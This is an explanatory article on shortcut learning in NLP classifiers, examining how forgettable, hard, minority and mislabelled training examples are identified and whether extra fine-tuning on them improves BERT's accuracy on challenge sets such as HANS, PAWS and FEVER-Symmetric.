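# Does removing hard or minority training examples hurt out-of-distribution generalisation? Evidence from debiasing by example forgetting

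## What are hard, minority and biased examples, and what does removing them mean?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs. When a surface feature accompanies one label in most of the examples, the classifier can score well by relying on that feature, even if it has little to do with why the label is right. Researchers call a link that holds for most of a dataset but not in general a spurious correlation, or more loosely a shortcut. The same dataset often contains a few examples that contradict the shortcut, and the question is whether a model needs them to handle data where the shortcut fails. Researchers studied this most directly between 2018 and 2023, mainly on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and its close relatives.

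### The word-overlap shortcut

Much of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022) gives the premise "A couple sits in the grass" with the hypothesis "People are outside". The label is entailment, because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The hypothesis "The couple is married" would be neutral, because the premise does not settle whether it is true. "Nobody is sitting down" would be a contradiction, because the premise makes it false.

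*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the premise "The president advised the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor advised the president". The words are the same, but the hypothesis does not follow. In a pair from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), "The judge was paid by the actor" does entail "The actor paid the judge", and every word of the hypothesis again occurs in the premise. A model could take the shortcut of answering "entailment" whenever the sentences share most of their words. The judge pair is a biased, or majority, example because this shortcut classifies it correctly, and the doctor pair is a minority example because the shortcut gets it wrong. "Biased" here does not refer to social prejudice.

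Word overlap is the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, |h ∩ p| / |h|. It is 1 for the doctor and the judge, and 0 for the couple in the grass. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one inference dataset, tested it on another, and sorted the test pairs by overlap. At full overlap, the model got 99.7% of the entailment pairs right but only 13.3% of the non-entailment pairs. Accuracy on non-entailment pairs was 83.0% when overlap was between 80% and full, so the familiar shortcut mostly affects pairs with complete overlap. The pattern reversed when at least one word matched but fewer than a fifth did, with accuracy of 55.5% on entailment pairs and 96.7% on non-entailment pairs. The couple in the grass is a minority example of this reversed kind.

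### Training sets and test sets

Researchers first pre-train a model such as BERT on large amounts of plain text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on examples from elsewhere. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) counts any test set collected independently of the training set as out-of-distribution. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) uses challenge sets, which are built so that a known shortcut fails. A good score on a challenge set is evidence that a model has stopped relying on that shortcut, but a model can do that without being robust in general. Three pairings of training set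 and challenge set recur.

MNLI, introduced by Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, has 392,702 training pairs. Annotators received a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. MNLI's counterpart, HANS, has 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. All of them have full word overlap, and half are labelled non-entailment, which merges neutral and contradiction. BERT got 0% right on the pairs that swap subject and object, like the doctor pair.

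QQP contains more than 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether the two are paraphrases. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, noticed that the two questions use exactly the same words in only about 1,000 pairs, and only a fifth of those pairs are non-paraphrases. They built the PAWS test set by swapping words and translating sentences back and forth, which yields pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on the Quora part of PAWS. About 31% of the pairs in that part are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score about the same as BERT.

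*FEVER* (Thorne and colleagues, 2018) pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia that supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. An important shortcut is the wording of the claim. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that 83% of training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes", a by-product of how annotators turned true claims into false ones. For the paper's test set, FEVER-Symmetric, the researchers wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each original pair, then paired each claim with each piece of evidence. Every claim therefore appears once with each of two labels, and a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary supporting and refuting pairs to 58.3% on the new ones.

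### Hard, minority and mislabelled are three different things

An example is hard if a model learns it late, unstably or never. Hardness is therefore relative to a model. Swayamdipta and colleagues measure it over the epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the data). Their confidence score for example *i* is the average probability that the model gives to the example's label *y*,

μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

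and their variability score is the standard deviation of that probability across the E epochs. Examples with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn" in their vocabulary, and those with high variability are "ambiguous"; both count as hard in the wider sense. One of their ambiguous cases has a premise about a smiling woman in a blue apron and the hypothesis "The woman is wearing a red dress". The label is neutral, and that seems right, since an apron goes over a dress. The hypothesis shares two of its seven words with the premise, so this hard example does not contradict the overlap shortcut at all.

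Whether an example is in the minority depends on the shortcut. One shortcut is to assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. McCoy and colleagues quote an MNLI pair that contradicts it: "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" does not entail "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". They counted 261 such pairs in the MNLI training set and 2,158 that support the shortcut. Tu and colleagues counted 727 contradicting pairs, presumably because they matched words differently, but either count is only a few hundred pairs out of nearly 400,000. Some of these may not be hard. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, without learning anything about word order.

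A mislabelled example has the wrong label, regardless of the model or the shortcut. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) found the film-review sentence "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" labelled "negative".

An example can have more than one of these properties. Swayamdipta and colleagues list a pair labelled contradiction, with the premise "Pedestrians walking down the street passing The Temple Bar" and the hypothesis "The pedestrians are outside". The label should be entailment, and the pair is in the hard-to-learn region, so it is both mislabelled and hard. Such cases are common in that region. The team trained a simple detector on the confidence score, ran it on SNLI, an older inference dataset, and checked a sample of the results by hand. Of the pairs it flagged, 76% were mislabelled or ambiguous to humans, compared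 with 4% of the pairs it did not flag.

A wrong label can also create a minority example. Tu and colleagues cite the QQP paraphrases "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". If an annotator had marked them as different, any search for non-paraphrases with the same words would have collected them as a counterexample. When Williams and colleagues had four more people label each MNLI development and test pair, the majority label differed from the original in 5.6% of cases. Nobody relabelled the training pairs in this way, but if the rate is similar there, about 22,000 training labels are doubtful, at least thirty times the number of full-overlap counterexamples. Many of these doubtful labels would reflect honest disagreements rather than mistakes.

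How quickly a network forgets examples can help distinguish mislabelled, rare and complex ones. Maini and colleagues trained a network on half of a dataset, then on only the other half, and recorded when it permanently forgot each example from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and examples from intrinsically complex groups hardly at all. The usual scores, which track only the first round of learning, separated these groups poorly. Removing examples by the usual learning-time score lowered accuracy, while removing the quickly forgotten ones could raise it.

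It is still difficult to tell mislabelled, hard and minority examples apart. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) shows that a model's uncertainty alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled skin-lesion image from a difficult one with the right label. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detectors tend to rate examples of rarer classes as less trustworthy unless the model's probabilities are calibrated first. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) tests a method for finding minority examples directly in a set of bird photographs where the background usually matches the species. The method found 70.4% of the minority examples, but only 169 of the 462 photographs it flagged were from the minority.

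### Biased models

Most methods need some way to find the examples that a shortcut can solve, and many use a biased model for this: one that its designers have deliberately made weak or partly blind. Where the biased model is right, the example probably fits a shortcut. Where it is wrong, the example may be in the minority. (Tracking what a network forgets during training is a related way of finding such examples.)

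A partial-input model receives only part of each example. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always predicting the most common label. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) uses the same kind of claim-only model as its biased model for FEVER. To build a partial-input model, the designer has to suspect in advance which part of the input contains the shortcut.

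A limited-capacity model receives the whole input but is too small to learn much beyond the easy patterns. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) used TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT's 110 million. It scored 66.9% on MNLI, 99.8% on the entailment half of HANS and 0.4% on the other half. The HANS scores are almost exactly what the overlap shortcut alone would produce. The paper also examined 1,000 training pairs that TinyBERT got confidently wrong. In 43% of them, it had predicted entailment when overlap was high, and in another 43% it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation.

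Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. It represents each sentence as the average of its word vectors, so "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" have identical representations. It still reached 64.0% accuracy on MNLI.

No biased model picks out only minority examples. TinyBERT and the bag-of-words model each get about a third of MNLI wrong, but there are only a few hundred full-overlap counterexamples, so most of the errors must be mislabelled or merely difficult pairs.

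### Four kinds of removal

Papers use "removing", "discarding" or "filtering out" for at least four interventions. The counts from McCoy and colleagues show how differently these interventions affect the evidence about word overlap. The last two rows use invented settings to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Intervention | Full-overlap pairs that support the shortcut | Full-overlap pairs that contradict it |
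|---|---|---|
| None | 2,158 | 261 |
| Delete minority examples from all training | 2,158 | 0 |
| Delete minority examples from a second phase only | 2,158 in the first phase | 261 in the first phase, 0 in the second |
| Down-weight biased examples to a tenth | count as about 216 | 261 |
| Delete half of the biased examples | 1,079 | 261 |

Deleting examples from the whole training set is the most drastic form of removal. Tu and colleagues did this with MNLI's non-entailment pairs, deleting those with the most overlap first. Once every high-overlap counterexample is gone, following the shortcut does not increase the model's loss on high-overlap pairs during fine-tuning, so any resistance to it has to come from pre-training or from less direct evidence.

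Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tune a model first on all the data and then on a smaller set of difficult examples. Rajaee and colleagues deleted minority examples only from this smaller set. Their model had already trained on every counterexample in the first phase, and the remaining difficult examples could still push it away from the shortcut in some other way. Their experiment therefore tests whether the second phase needs counterexamples, not whether training as a whole does.

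Down-weighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested a simple version that weights each example by one minus the probability that the biased model assigns to the correct label. If that probability is 0.99, a hundred such examples together count as much as one example at full weight. The method depends on the biased model being confident. If the model assigns about 50% to the correct label for nearly every example, the weights are almost equal and training changes little.

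A subtler version, the product of experts, multiplies the probabilities of the biased model and the main model during training, then uses the main model alone. Sanh and colleagues analyse the two-label case, where *w* is the biased model's raw score for the correct label and *m* is the main model's. The loss is −(m + w) + log(1 + e^(m+w)), so the gradient on *m*, which determines how strongly the example affects the main model, has size 1 − σ(m + w), where σ turns a raw score into a probability. If the main model starts undecided (m = 0), the gradient's size is 0.5 when the biased model is also undecided, 0.993 when it is confidently wrong (w = −5), and 0.007 when it is confidently right (w = 5). As *w* increases further, the gradient approaches zero, so down-weighting the example becomes equivalent to deleting it.

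Deleting biased examples is close to the opposite of deleting minority ones. Without adding counterexamples, it raises their share of the full-overlap pairs in the table from 11% to 19%. Swayamdipta and colleagues tried a strong form of this, training on only the third of the data that their scores ranked as hardest or most ambiguous. This carries a different risk, because the model may be learning the task as well as the shortcut from the easy examples.

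Any deletion also shrinks the dataset. Careful studies therefore include a random-removal control, which deletes the same number of examples at random. If accuracy falls further than it does in the control, the extra fall must be due to which examples were removed. The control does not account for mislabelling. Deleting examples by difficulty removes mislabelled examples along with genuine counterexamples, and the gain from losing the wrong labels can hide the damage from losing the counterexamples.

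## How are forgettable examples found during training, and are they the minority examples?

During training, a neural network can classify an example correctly and then get it wrong the next time it comes up. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) called this a forgetting event in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*. The name comes from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill while it learns a new task. They suspected that something similar happens within a single task, because networks learn from small batches of examples and the adjustment that suits one batch can undo what the network learned from another.

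Training on similar examples helps keep a network from forgetting an example, because it reinforces the right answer. A counterexample to a shortcut gets much less of this reinforcement, because most of the dataset teaches the network to use the shortcut, which gives the wrong answer for that example. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore proposed using forgetting to find minority examples without knowing the shortcut in advance.

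### Counting forgetting events

For every training example, the algorithm keeps two numbers, which both start at 0. One records whether the network got the example right at its last presentation (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The other counts forgetting events. Each time the example turns up in a batch, four things happen:

1. The network predicts a label for the example.
2. If the stored result is 1 and the new prediction is wrong, the count goes up by one.
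3. The new result replaces the stored one.
4. The network trains on the batch.

The check comes before the training step, so it tests whether the network has retained what it learned from the example last time, after the updates on other examples since.

The table shows invented probabilities that a network gives to the correct label at five presentations. The task has two labels, so a prediction is right when the probability is above 0.5.

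| Example | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned early, never forgotten | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learned late, never forgotten | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Forgotten once | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Never learned | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

For the example that the network forgets once, the stored result starts at 0. The first prediction is wrong, so the result stays at 0 and no forgetting is counted. The second is right, so the result becomes 1. The third is wrong, so the result drops back to 0 and the forgetting count rises to one. The network then relearns the example and doesn't forget it again.

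A network that never gets an example right cannot go from right to wrong on it, so the example's forgetting count stays at 0, the same as for the easiest examples. Toneva and colleagues therefore rank never-learned examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. They call an example "unforgettable" if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards, and "forgettable" if the network forgets it at least once, so strictly a never-learned example is neither. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues count never-learned examples as forgettable too.

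Checking every example after every update would take far too much computation. Checking each example only when it is presented for training adds little, since the network has to make that prediction anyway. But this gives a lower bound on how often an example is forgotten, because the network may forget and relearn it between presentations. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues recorded results once per epoch for five epochs, so they could observe at most two forgetting events per example. Most of their forgettable examples were either never learned or forgotten exactly once, so forgetting in their experiments is closer to a yes-or-no property than a graded score.

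### How repeatable the counts are

Toneva and colleagues trained networks on image datasets with five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images were unforgettable in all five runs. The share fell to 75.3% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every digit in the same way, and to 31.3% on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network classified 96% of test images correctly, but more than two-thirds of the training images were forgotten or never learned in at least one run. Since most CIFAR-10 images are forgettable by this measure, being forgettable can hardly identify minority examples by itself.

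The forgetting counts were fairly stable across seeds. On CIFAR-10, their average correlation was 0.892 between two seeds and 0.976 between totals over two sets of five seeds. To see how much forgetting happens by chance, the researchers also applied shuffled updates to a copy of the network. The copy forgot each example at most twice on average, and usually less than once.

Difficulty scores can be highly correlated across runs and still differ for individual examples. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and compared several difficulty scores, including forgetting counts. They averaged each score over five runs, split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, and repeated this with five other runs. Between 5% and 20% of the images changed halves, depending on the score. Scores generally varied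 more from run to run for harder images. Toneva and colleagues likewise found narrow confidence intervals for the least-forgotten examples. It is therefore easier to identify unforgettable examples reliably than to rank the most forgettable ones, which are the ones needed to find minority examples.

Forgetting also depends partly on the network. Toneva and colleagues found that a small network and a much deeper one agreed reasonably well about which CIFAR-10 images are unforgettable, and that a ranking from one network was good enough to choose images to delete for another. Agreement was weaker in more recent fine-tuning experiments. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned two pre-trained image models, a convolutional network and a transformer, on retinal scans and on bird photographs, then ranked the images by their rate of forgetting. Rank correlations between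 runs of the same model ranged from 0.37 to 0.59. On the retinal scans, the correlation between runs was 0.45 for one model and 0.59 for the other, but the correlation between the two models was only 0.30.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.892. The rate comes from fitting a curve of steady decay, but fewer than 1% of the images followed such a curve, because networks usually relearn what they forget. This poor fit could lower the agreement. But BERT is also a pre-trained model that researchers fine-tune, so the high stability of networks trained from scratch may not carry over to it.

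### Wrong labels and odd images

Toneva and colleagues tested directly whether mislabelled examples are forgotten more often. They randomly changed the labels of 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images and counted forgetting events. The most forgotten images were those with changed labels, and none of the changed images was unforgettable. The same images were forgotten much less often with their original labels, so the labels, rather than the images themselves, must have caused the difference.

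A similar problem occurs naturally in CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with a hundred classes. The 36 images the network forgot most often are all in the training set more than once, under different labels. One photograph is labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "mouse" and "shrew". The network can't predict both labels for the same image, so training on the "girl" copy pushes it away from the right answer for the "baby" copy, and vice versa.

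Correctly labelled examples can also be forgotten often if their images are noisy enough. When the researchers instead added heavy noise to the pixels of 20% of the images, the forgetting counts of those images looked much like those of the mislabelled ones. This fits the broader classification in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), which distinguishes mislabelled examples from atypical ones and from outliers such as pixelated images. All three kinds can occur in data without a shortcut.

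Doubtful labels could make up about a third of MNLI's forgettable examples. The relabelled development and test pairs suggest that about 22,000 training labels are doubtful, and the forgettable set has about 63,000 examples. The true share is probably lower, because annotators' mistakes can be easier to learn than the random label changes in the label-noise test, which follow no pattern. If an annotator wrongly marks a high-overlap pair as entailment, the label agrees with the shortcut, and a model may learn the pair early and never forget it.

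### Why use shallow models?

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues wanted to make BERT more robust, but they mostly used two much smaller models to find the forgettable examples. These were the bag-of-words model, with 560,000 parameters, and a BiLSTM, a 2-million-parameter network that reads each sentence word by word in both directions. Both models turn the premise and hypothesis into separate lists of numbers, *p* and *h*, then pass *p*, *h*, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product to a small classifier.

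There were three reasons for using small models to find forgettable examples. Small models train quickly, taking four to six minutes per epoch compared with 20 to 30 for BERT on the same machine. Because they are weaker, they also tend to forget more examples, which gives a larger and more varied set. Finally, a large model can memorise individual counterexamples and may then retain them for the rest of training. A smaller model has less capacity to do this, so the examples it forgets should be more representative of the minority.

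| Model | Accuracy on MNLI development pairs | Forgettable training pairs | Share of the 392,703 training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 64.0% | 63,390 | 16.1% |
| BiLSTM | 69.6% | 46,740 | 11.9% |
| BERT | 84.5% | 17,748 | 4.5% |

An even more restricted model, given only seven hand-made features such as word overlap, had about 200,000 forgettable pairs, or half of the training set. But more accurate models do not always have fewer forgettable pairs. On QQP, the BiLSTM had more than the bag-of-words model (76,634 vs. 71,116), even though it was more accurate (84.3% vs. 81.1%).

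The figures also cast some doubt on the memorisation argument. Any training pair that a model gets wrong at the last check is forgettable by definition, because the model has either forgotten it or never learned it. The bag-of-words model therefore got at most 16.1% of the training pairs wrong at that point, but it got 36% of the development pairs wrong, so it must have memorised many training pairs. If some of these were counterexamples that it learned once and never forgot, they are missing from the forgettable set.

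### Are forgettable examples minority examples?

To check whether the forgettable examples were minority examples, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues looked at two known shortcuts: high word overlap suggests entailment, and a word such as "not" or "never" in the hypothesis suggests contradiction. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words across both. This is stricter than the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise. If all the words in a five-word hypothesis appear in a twenty-word premise, and neither sentence repeats a word, that share is 1 but the Jaccard index is only 0.25.

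For the second shortcut, they counted pairs whose hypothesis contains "not", "no", "doesn't", "don't", "never" or "any". The table gives both comparisons for MNLI.

| Set of pairs | Average overlap, entailment | Average overlap, other labels | With a listed word, contradiction | With a listed word, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs | 0.33 | 0.22 | 31.5% | 10.4% |
| Bag-of-words forgettables | 0.26 | 0.30 | 9.9% | 11.5% |
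| BiLSTM forgettables | 0.25 | 0.28 | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| BERT forgettables | 0.26 | 0.26 | 14.2% | 12.3% |

Entailment pairs have more overlap than other pairs in the whole training set, but less among the forgettable examples of the two shallow models. Among BERT's forgettable examples, the difference disappears. The link between contradiction words and the contradiction label also weakens among the forgettable examples of BERT and the other shallow model, and it reverses among those of the bag-of-words model.

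The results for the other datasets are less uniform. In QQP, the average overlap is 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for non-paraphrases, but 0.48 and 0.49 among the bag-of-words forgettables. In FEVER, the average overlaps change from 0.19 and 0.15 to 0.18 and 0.17, so the gap narrows but does not reverse. The change in contradiction words is much larger. They occur in 16.4% of all refuted claims and 1.2% of other claims, but in 1.6% and 3.1% among the bag-of-words forgettables.

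Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues conclude from the averages that minority examples are more common among the forgettables than in a random sample of equal size, and the evidence supports this. But they also describe the second round of training as fine-tuning on the "minorities only", although the averages cannot show that even most forgettables are minority examples.

A shifted average is compatible with many different mixtures. Suppose that ordinary non-entailment pairs in the forgettable set have an average overlap of 0.22, as in the full dataset, and that clear counterexamples average 0.80. Then 14% of counterexamples is enough to raise the overall average to 0.30:

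0.86 × 0.22 + 0.14 × 0.80 ≈ 0.30.

The same average could arise without any clear counterexamples if every pair had slightly more overlap than usual. An overlap of 0.30 is also not high, since it means that fewer than a third of the distinct words in a pair occur in both sentences.

By the published counts, counterexamples to the overlap shortcut and to the negation shortcut are each a minority of the forgettable examples. McCoy and colleagues found 261 full-overlap counterexamples in MNLI. Even if all of them were among the 63,390 bag-of-words forgettables, they would make up 0.4% of the set, or 1.1% with Tu and colleagues' count of 727. Counterexamples to the negation shortcut are pairs that contain one of the listed words but are not labelled contradiction. Only 11.5% of the non-contradiction forgettables contain such a word, so these counterexamples make up at most 11.5% of the whole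 set.

The table suggests that the correlation reverses, despite there being so few counterexamples, mostly because biased examples are removed. The share of contradiction pairs with a listed word falls from 31.5% in the full training set to 9.9% in the bag-of-words forgettables, while the share among the other labels barely rises, from 10.4% to 11.5%. The bag-of-words model learned the pairs that fit the shortcut and did not forget them, so they are missing from the forgettable set.

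The shortcut is still much weaker among the forgettable pairs. If a third of the pairs in each set are contradictions, then contradictions make up 60% of the MNLI pairs with a listed word, but only 30% of such pairs among the forgettables. Since there are three labels, 33% would mean that the words carry no information. A model trained on the forgettable pairs therefore gains almost nothing from this shortcut, even though nine-tenths of those pairs are not counterexamples to it.

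The same pattern appears with a method unrelated to forgetting, in a dataset where the minority examples are known. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flags bird photographs whose predicted label changes when the image is blurred. It flagged photographs from the minority groups at about ten times the rate of the others, but most of the flagged photographs still came from the majority because it makes up 95% of the dataset.

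Some of the remaining forgettable examples probably contradict other shortcuts that nobody has listed, since language datasets have many regularities. But if we assume that every example a shallow model forgets contradicts something the model relies on, then "minority" means the same as "hard", and it would also cover every mislabelled pair.

### Other ways to measure difficulty

Forgetting is one of several scores that researchers compute from a training run. The simplest alternative is the final loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the trained model gives the correct label. Swayamdipta and colleagues use confidence and variability, which are the mean and standard deviation of the correct label's probability across epochs, and correctness, which is the fraction of epochs in which the model predicts the right label. Their method is called dataset cartography because it plots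 examples on a map with confidence and variability as axes.

The EL2N score comes from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. It measures the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct answer early in training, averaged over several runs:

EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂.

Here *p*(*x*) lists the probabilities of all labels, and *y* has a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels, the distance is √2 times one minus the probability of the correct label. The score is an easily computed proxy for how much the network adjusts when it trains on an example. An example that causes only small adjustments can only slightly influence how the network learns the other examples.

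The measures give different results on the four invented examples from the start. The comparison uses EL2N at the second presentation of a single run to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Example | Forgetting events | Final loss | Confidence | Variability | Correctness | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned early, never forgotten | 0 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.8 | 0.42 |
| Learned late, never forgotten | 0 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
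| Forgotten once | 1 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Never learned | 0, ranked as infinite | 2.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.27 |

Final loss separates only the never-learned example from the rest, because the network has relearned the forgotten one by the end of training. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) found this kind of difference in language models. It measured forgetting by how much surprisal, the loss on the next word, rose during training. The correlation between forgetting and final surprisal was 0.622. Of the 269 examples that ranked among the most forgettable but had very low final surprisal, 92% showed a sudden rise in surprisal from which the model later recovered. Another 32 examples showed little forgetting but had high final surprisal. For most of these, surprisal had hardly changed from its initial value, so the model had never learned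 them.

Selecting examples by final loss also requires a cutoff. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues note that choosing the best one would mean consulting the out-of-distribution test set, which should stay unseen. Selecting by forgetting avoids this choice, because an example counts as forgettable after one forgetting event. In their comparison on MNLI, forgettable examples also gave better results than the highest-loss examples for the percentages they tried.

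Cartography uses the whole training run but ignores the order of events. The late-learned example and the forgotten one in the table have the same five probabilities in a different order, so their confidence, variability and correctness are identical. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues describe forgetting as a coarser measure of variance, which is roughly right, but high variability can also come from steady improvement without any forgetting. The forgettable set spans more than one region of the map. Its never-learned members have low confidence and low variability, which places them among the hard-to-learn examples, while many of the forgotten ones will be ambiguous.

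EL2N has a looser mathematical link to forgetting. With two labels, the network gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5 whenever it forgets an example, so its error, one minus that probability, is at least 0.5. The number of forgetting events therefore cannot exceed twice the sum of the errors over all presentations. Paul and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for a simplified case. The actual count can be lower than the bound, as the table shows. The errors of the late-learned example and the forgotten one both sum to 1.9, which would allow three events each, but the first has none and the second has one. A score taken early in training can also miss a later event, as it does for the forgotten example here.

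On real data, the measures agree more than these examples might suggest. On CIFAR-10, Paul and colleagues found that EL2N and forgetting had the highest rank correlation of the three pairs of scores they compared. This is weak evidence, because the third score came from untrained networks and predicted poorly which examples matter. In a better test, Kwok and colleagues averaged most scores over 40 runs and found rank correlations above 0.6 between all the scores, including forgetting, EL2N, average loss and average accuracy over training (the same quantity as correctness). A single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. Four scores, including forgetting, also had some variation of their own, which came to about 10% in total.

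That common factor is difficulty in general, so the scores could agree without any of them identifying minority examples. Mislabelled examples also tend to get high EL2N scores. When Paul and colleagues randomised 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the affected images tended to score higher than the rest, and higher than they had with their original labels.

There is a theoretical reason to expect minority examples among the hard ones all the same. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse an idealised, very wide network that can use either a core feature, such as the bird in a photograph, or a spurious one, such as the background. Let β_c and β_s be the strengths of these features and α the fraction of majority examples. Early in training, the spurious feature dominates if

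β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the majority share minus the minority share, because the spurious feature points to the wrong class in minority examples. In the bird photographs, α is about 0.95, so the background needs to be only 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If α were 0.6, it would need to be five times as strong. When the condition holds, the expected loss at first falls below log 2 (the loss of an undecided model) for majority examples and rises above it for minority examples. Any score that increases with the loss, including EL2N, therefore tends to rank minority examples as harder.

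The same analysis shows that such a score is ambiguous because it combines the difficulty of the core feature with that of the spurious one. An ordinary bird on the wrong background can therefore score higher than an unusual bird on the usual background. Fazla and Hashemi found that removing the backgrounds considerably changed the EL2N scores of their sample photographs. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compared five scores on ten datasets with known shortcuts, and found that the bias of the selected subset depended strongly on the score, the selection rule and the subset size.

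The theorem does not extend directly to forgetting. A network can have a high loss on a minority example early on, then learn it and never forget it, as with the late-learned example in the table, and the example's forgetting count will be 0. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.56 between how late the network first learns an example and how often it forgets it. Using a shallow model may help, because the bag-of-words model cannot distinguish the two sentences about the president and the doctor. It therefore has no general way to learn that one does not entail the other, and is likely to forget the pair or never learn it. BERT can tell the two sentences apart, so it may learn the pair late and keep it, in which case BERT's forgetting counts could not be used to find it.

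## Does extra training on forgettable examples improve accuracy under distribution shift?

Forgettable sets contain many mislabelled or difficult pairs, but the known shortcuts are much weaker in them than in the full training data. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues therefore used them for further training, to correct a model that had already learned the task. BERT's accuracy rose by 7.6 points on HANS and fell by 1.3 points on MNLI. The method did not help on every test set, and part of the gain on HANS seems to come from the model predicting "entailment" less often overall.

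### The two-phase procedure

A shallow model first identifies the forgettable examples. BERT then goes through two phases of fine-tuning:

1. It trains on the whole dataset for three epochs in the ordinary way.
2. Starting from the resulting weights, it trains for three more epochs on the forgettable examples only, at a lower learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights).

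The learning rate drops from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ for MNLI and QQP, and from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for FEVER. The loss function stays the same.

The second phase is a fairly small correction. MNLI has 63,390 pairs that are forgettable for the bag-of-words model, so training on them takes about a sixth as many updates as the first phase. The learning rate is also a fifth of that used in the first phase.

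### Results on HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric

The table gives BERT's accuracy on MNLI and HANS. The seven-feature model is the very restricted one whose hand-made features include word overlap.

| Second phase | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| Bag-of-words forgettables | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| BiLSTM forgettables | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| BERT's own forgettables | 83.0% | 68.9% |
| Seven-feature model's forgettables | 83.9% | 69.5% |
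| 63,390 random training pairs | 84.3% | 63.6% |

The random pairs are the important control, and they raised HANS accuracy by only 0.7 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of ordinary fine-tuning. The extra epochs and lower learning rate therefore can't explain the gain from the forgettables. The control doesn't show which property of the forgettables matters, because they differ from random pairs in difficulty, in how well they fit the shortcuts, and probably in label quality.

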